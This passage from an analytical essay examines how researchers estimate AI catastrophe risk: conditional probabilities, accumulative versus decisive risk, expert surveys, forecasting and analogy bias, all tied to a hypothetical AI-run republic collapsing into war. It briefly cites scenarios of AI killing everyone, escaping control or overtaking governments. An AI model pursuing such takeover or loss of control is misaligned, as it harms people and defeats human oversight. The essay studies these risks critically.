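This example uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic. If each of the five claims has a 10% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 in 100. Two people who assign 10% and 50% to each claim would therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

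When the probabilities of a scenario's steps are multiplied together, each should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. People often judge each step separately and then multiply, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of all countries have weak institutions that make every step 90% likely, and the other half have strong ones that make every step 10% likely. Each step has a 50% chance on average. But once the first step has happened, the country probably has weak institutions, and the chance of the next step rises to 82%.

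| Average chance of each step | All five, if independent | All five, with weak and strong countries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (half of countries are weak) | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10% (one country in ten is weak) | 0.001% | 5.9% |

In the second row, each step is 90% likely in weak countries and about 1% likely in the rest. The shared cause makes the full sequence almost 6,000 times as likely, although no single step is more likely on average.

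Sienicki and Sienicki explain that average losses from different failures add up the same way whether or not the failures are linked. In the first row, 2.5 of the five steps happen on average in both versions. The link changes how often all five happen together, which is what matters for a catastrophe.

A shared cause can also make the sequence less likely. Thorough surveillance might encourage a state to delegate more and also make it harder for armed groups to form. If half of countries have a 90% chance of delegating and a 10% chance of armed groups forming, and the other half have the reverse, the chance of both is 9%. Multiplying the two averages, which are 50% each, would give 25%.

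Additional routes to catastrophe raise the total risk. Ten independent routes with a 3.1% chance each would give a 27% chance that at least one leads there. Routes to the same disaster usually share some steps, though. If all ten need a national war to become a global one, their combined chance can't be higher than the chance of that step.

The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. Someone who divided the same story into ten steps and gave each a 50% chance would put its overall probability at about 0.1% instead of 3%. A good analyst would give the smaller steps higher probabilities, because each assumes less, but people who try to sound cautious about every step may not.

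Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safeguard only by how bad the remaining disasters are. Suppose that, without a safeguard, 100 states would break down over a long period, 10 of them catastrophically. A tested backup payroll prevents 60 of the milder breakdowns and two of the catastrophes. Eight of the remaining 38 breakdowns are catastrophes, so the share has risen from 10% to 21%, even though the safeguard has greatly reduced the number of breakdowns and prevented some catastrophes.

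### Slow decline and sudden shocks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI that kills everyone. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they weaken its economy, politics and security, and trouble in one spreads to the others. Some problems also reinforce themselves, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds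 by watching them even more closely.

The republic's breakdown was mostly accumulative. In its first year of automation, a fuel cut in the north would have led to angry phone calls and perhaps a new formula within weeks. In its fifteenth year, the same cut started the events that led to war. Very little went wrong in the years between, but the republic grew more dependent on systems that worked well. An official who looked for a rise in incidents would therefore have seen no warning. Measuring how long people needed to restore the payroll by hand would have been more useful.

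Kasirzadeh doesn't try to set a threshold for how much weakening is too much, which limits the theory's use for prediction. Almost any decline could look like the early part of a catastrophe, and because she allows for partial recoveries along the way, an improvement wouldn't refute the theory either. The scenario also meets her definition only if the republic could never recover, and most countries do recover from civil wars.

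The distinction between a sudden shock and a slow loss of resilience is most useful for deciding when to act. A government should try to prevent a particular shock if that is the main danger, but when a country is slowly losing resilience, stopping one trigger still leaves it vulnerable to the next.

*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal essay that Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research posted in early 2025, describes a faster route to a similar result. Several AI companies race each other while governments struggle to understand what is happening. Several dangers grow at once, including war between states, misuse of AI, a company or country that becomes too powerful, and AI that nobody controls. Everyone behaves understandably given the pressure, but they fail to coordinate, and at least one of the dangers ends in an irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn compares the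 mood to the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

He presents this as his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, but he thinks AI development could also go very well. He finds the scenario unsatisfying because it doesn't show which danger people should work on first.

The reasoning in *Catastrophe through Chaos* fits the last months of the republic well, although the essay doesn't mention civil war after the failure of an AI government. The dockers wanted heating for their families, the governor wanted to protect the fuel, and each side had reasons to doubt the other's offer. The essay fits the previous fifteen years less well because it assumes that AI will go from transforming the economy to superintelligence in six months to three years, and the republic had much longer than that to train clerks.

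It is also hard to imagine evidence against the claim that one of many things will go wrong. Ordinary successes, like ordinary failures, can combine, as South Korea's improvised substitutes did after its data centre fire.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat political breakdown mainly as something that makes other disasters harder to contain. If people don't trust official announcements, a government will find it harder to deal with a blackout or a pandemic. A society can keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to send them where they are needed. Their discussion of political destabilisation covers false information and trust, but not a public that refuses to be governed by AI.

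Catastrophic-risk researchers cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on questions such as how well pre-release tests reflect a system's behaviour in use. On political destabilisation, they rely on OECD work on information integrity.

### Asking people how likely it is

When there are no past cases to count, researchers often ask people for estimates. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered American voters and 118 researchers who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks over the next decade or two. Because the survey dates from 2023, its results are now mainly of historical interest.

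The question about an unacceptable AI government described an AI that "overtakes existing global governments". The question about a collapse into anarchy gave the example of people losing control of automated food production and distribution. Both the voters and the researchers thought such extreme outcomes were less likely than economic disruption or a loss of privacy, but would do more damage. The voters considered the extreme outcomes more likely than the researchers did.

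People who expected an unacceptable AI government to be very damaging usually said the same about a collapse. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.81 among researchers and 0.74 among voters, where 1 is a perfect match. This may partly be because some people consider every disaster severe and so rate both highly.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since fewer than 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers the survey team emailed completed the survey. Those who did may have been especially worried about AI, or especially keen to show that others shouldn't worry. The slider for each answer started at zero, which could have lowered the estimates. The wording also fits this scenario poorly, because an AI that overtakes governments has seized power, whereas officials gave the AI in the scenario its power.

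Forecasters have also considered a threshold very close to the one used here for a global catastrophe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave about 2%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. These figures cover every way that AI could cause so many deaths, so the chance of this happening through the breakdown of an AI-governed state must be lower.

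A more useful survey would ask about one step at a time. Public administration specialists could estimate how likely a government is to lose its fallback capacity after delegating most of its work. Conflict researchers could then estimate the risk of civil war in a rich country that suddenly stopped paying its soldiers. AI researchers have no particular expertise in either question.

### Stories, categories and analogies

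Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Likewise, the burnt substation makes the imaginary republic's war easier to picture, but each added detail makes that exact sequence of events less likely.

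People can also overlook whatever a diagram leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several main branches, the share of failures people assigned to "all other problems" rose to only about 14%, when it should have risen to nearly half. Barrett and Baum sensibly include boxes for "other" causes in their tree, but this experiment suggests that readers will give those boxes too little weight.

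The way researchers categorise risks can also influence their conclusions. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that, because they found so many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, there are probably more. But the number they found depends on how finely they divide the possibilities, just as the 60 routes in the breakdown tree would become 45 if it treated lost skills and too few people as one problem. Classifications can vary even within one paper. Chin lists the order of gradual loss of control as variable in one part of the paper and first-order in the summary, and acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

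Researchers can easily choose analogies that fit what they already want to show. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 military coup in Chile, and gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares. The crash shows how slowly growing dependence can end in sudden failure, but the market rebounded in less than half an hour, so an optimist could cite it as evidence that automated systems recover quickly.

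It would be fairer to choose the cases before looking at their outcomes. A researcher could list every national government that lost a major computer system for more than a week, then count how many fell into civil war. Thirty such cases with no wars would be too few to rule out a risk as high as about 10%. None of those governments would have been run by AI, so the result would be only a starting point for an estimate.

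Researchers who use scenarios have a good reply to many of these criticisms. They are looking for weak points, and they don't need to predict the future to find them. Barrett and Baum argue that their model can guide action even without probabilities. A fire drill is useful even though nobody expects a fire to start in the room named in the drill. The republic's story includes a weak point of this kind, since its clerks lack the legal power to issue payments. Fixing that would also help after a flood or an ordinary cyberattack.

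An imaginative analyst can find more weak points than a government can afford to fix, so the government needs a way to decide how much to spend. One way is to work out how large a reduction in risk would justify the cost. Suppose a reserve of officials costs £50 million a year and a breakdown would cost the country £100 billion. The reserve is worth paying for if it lowers the yearly chance of a breakdown by at least 1 in 2,000. Ministers would still have to judge whether it does, but that is much easier than estimating the chance of a global catastrophe.
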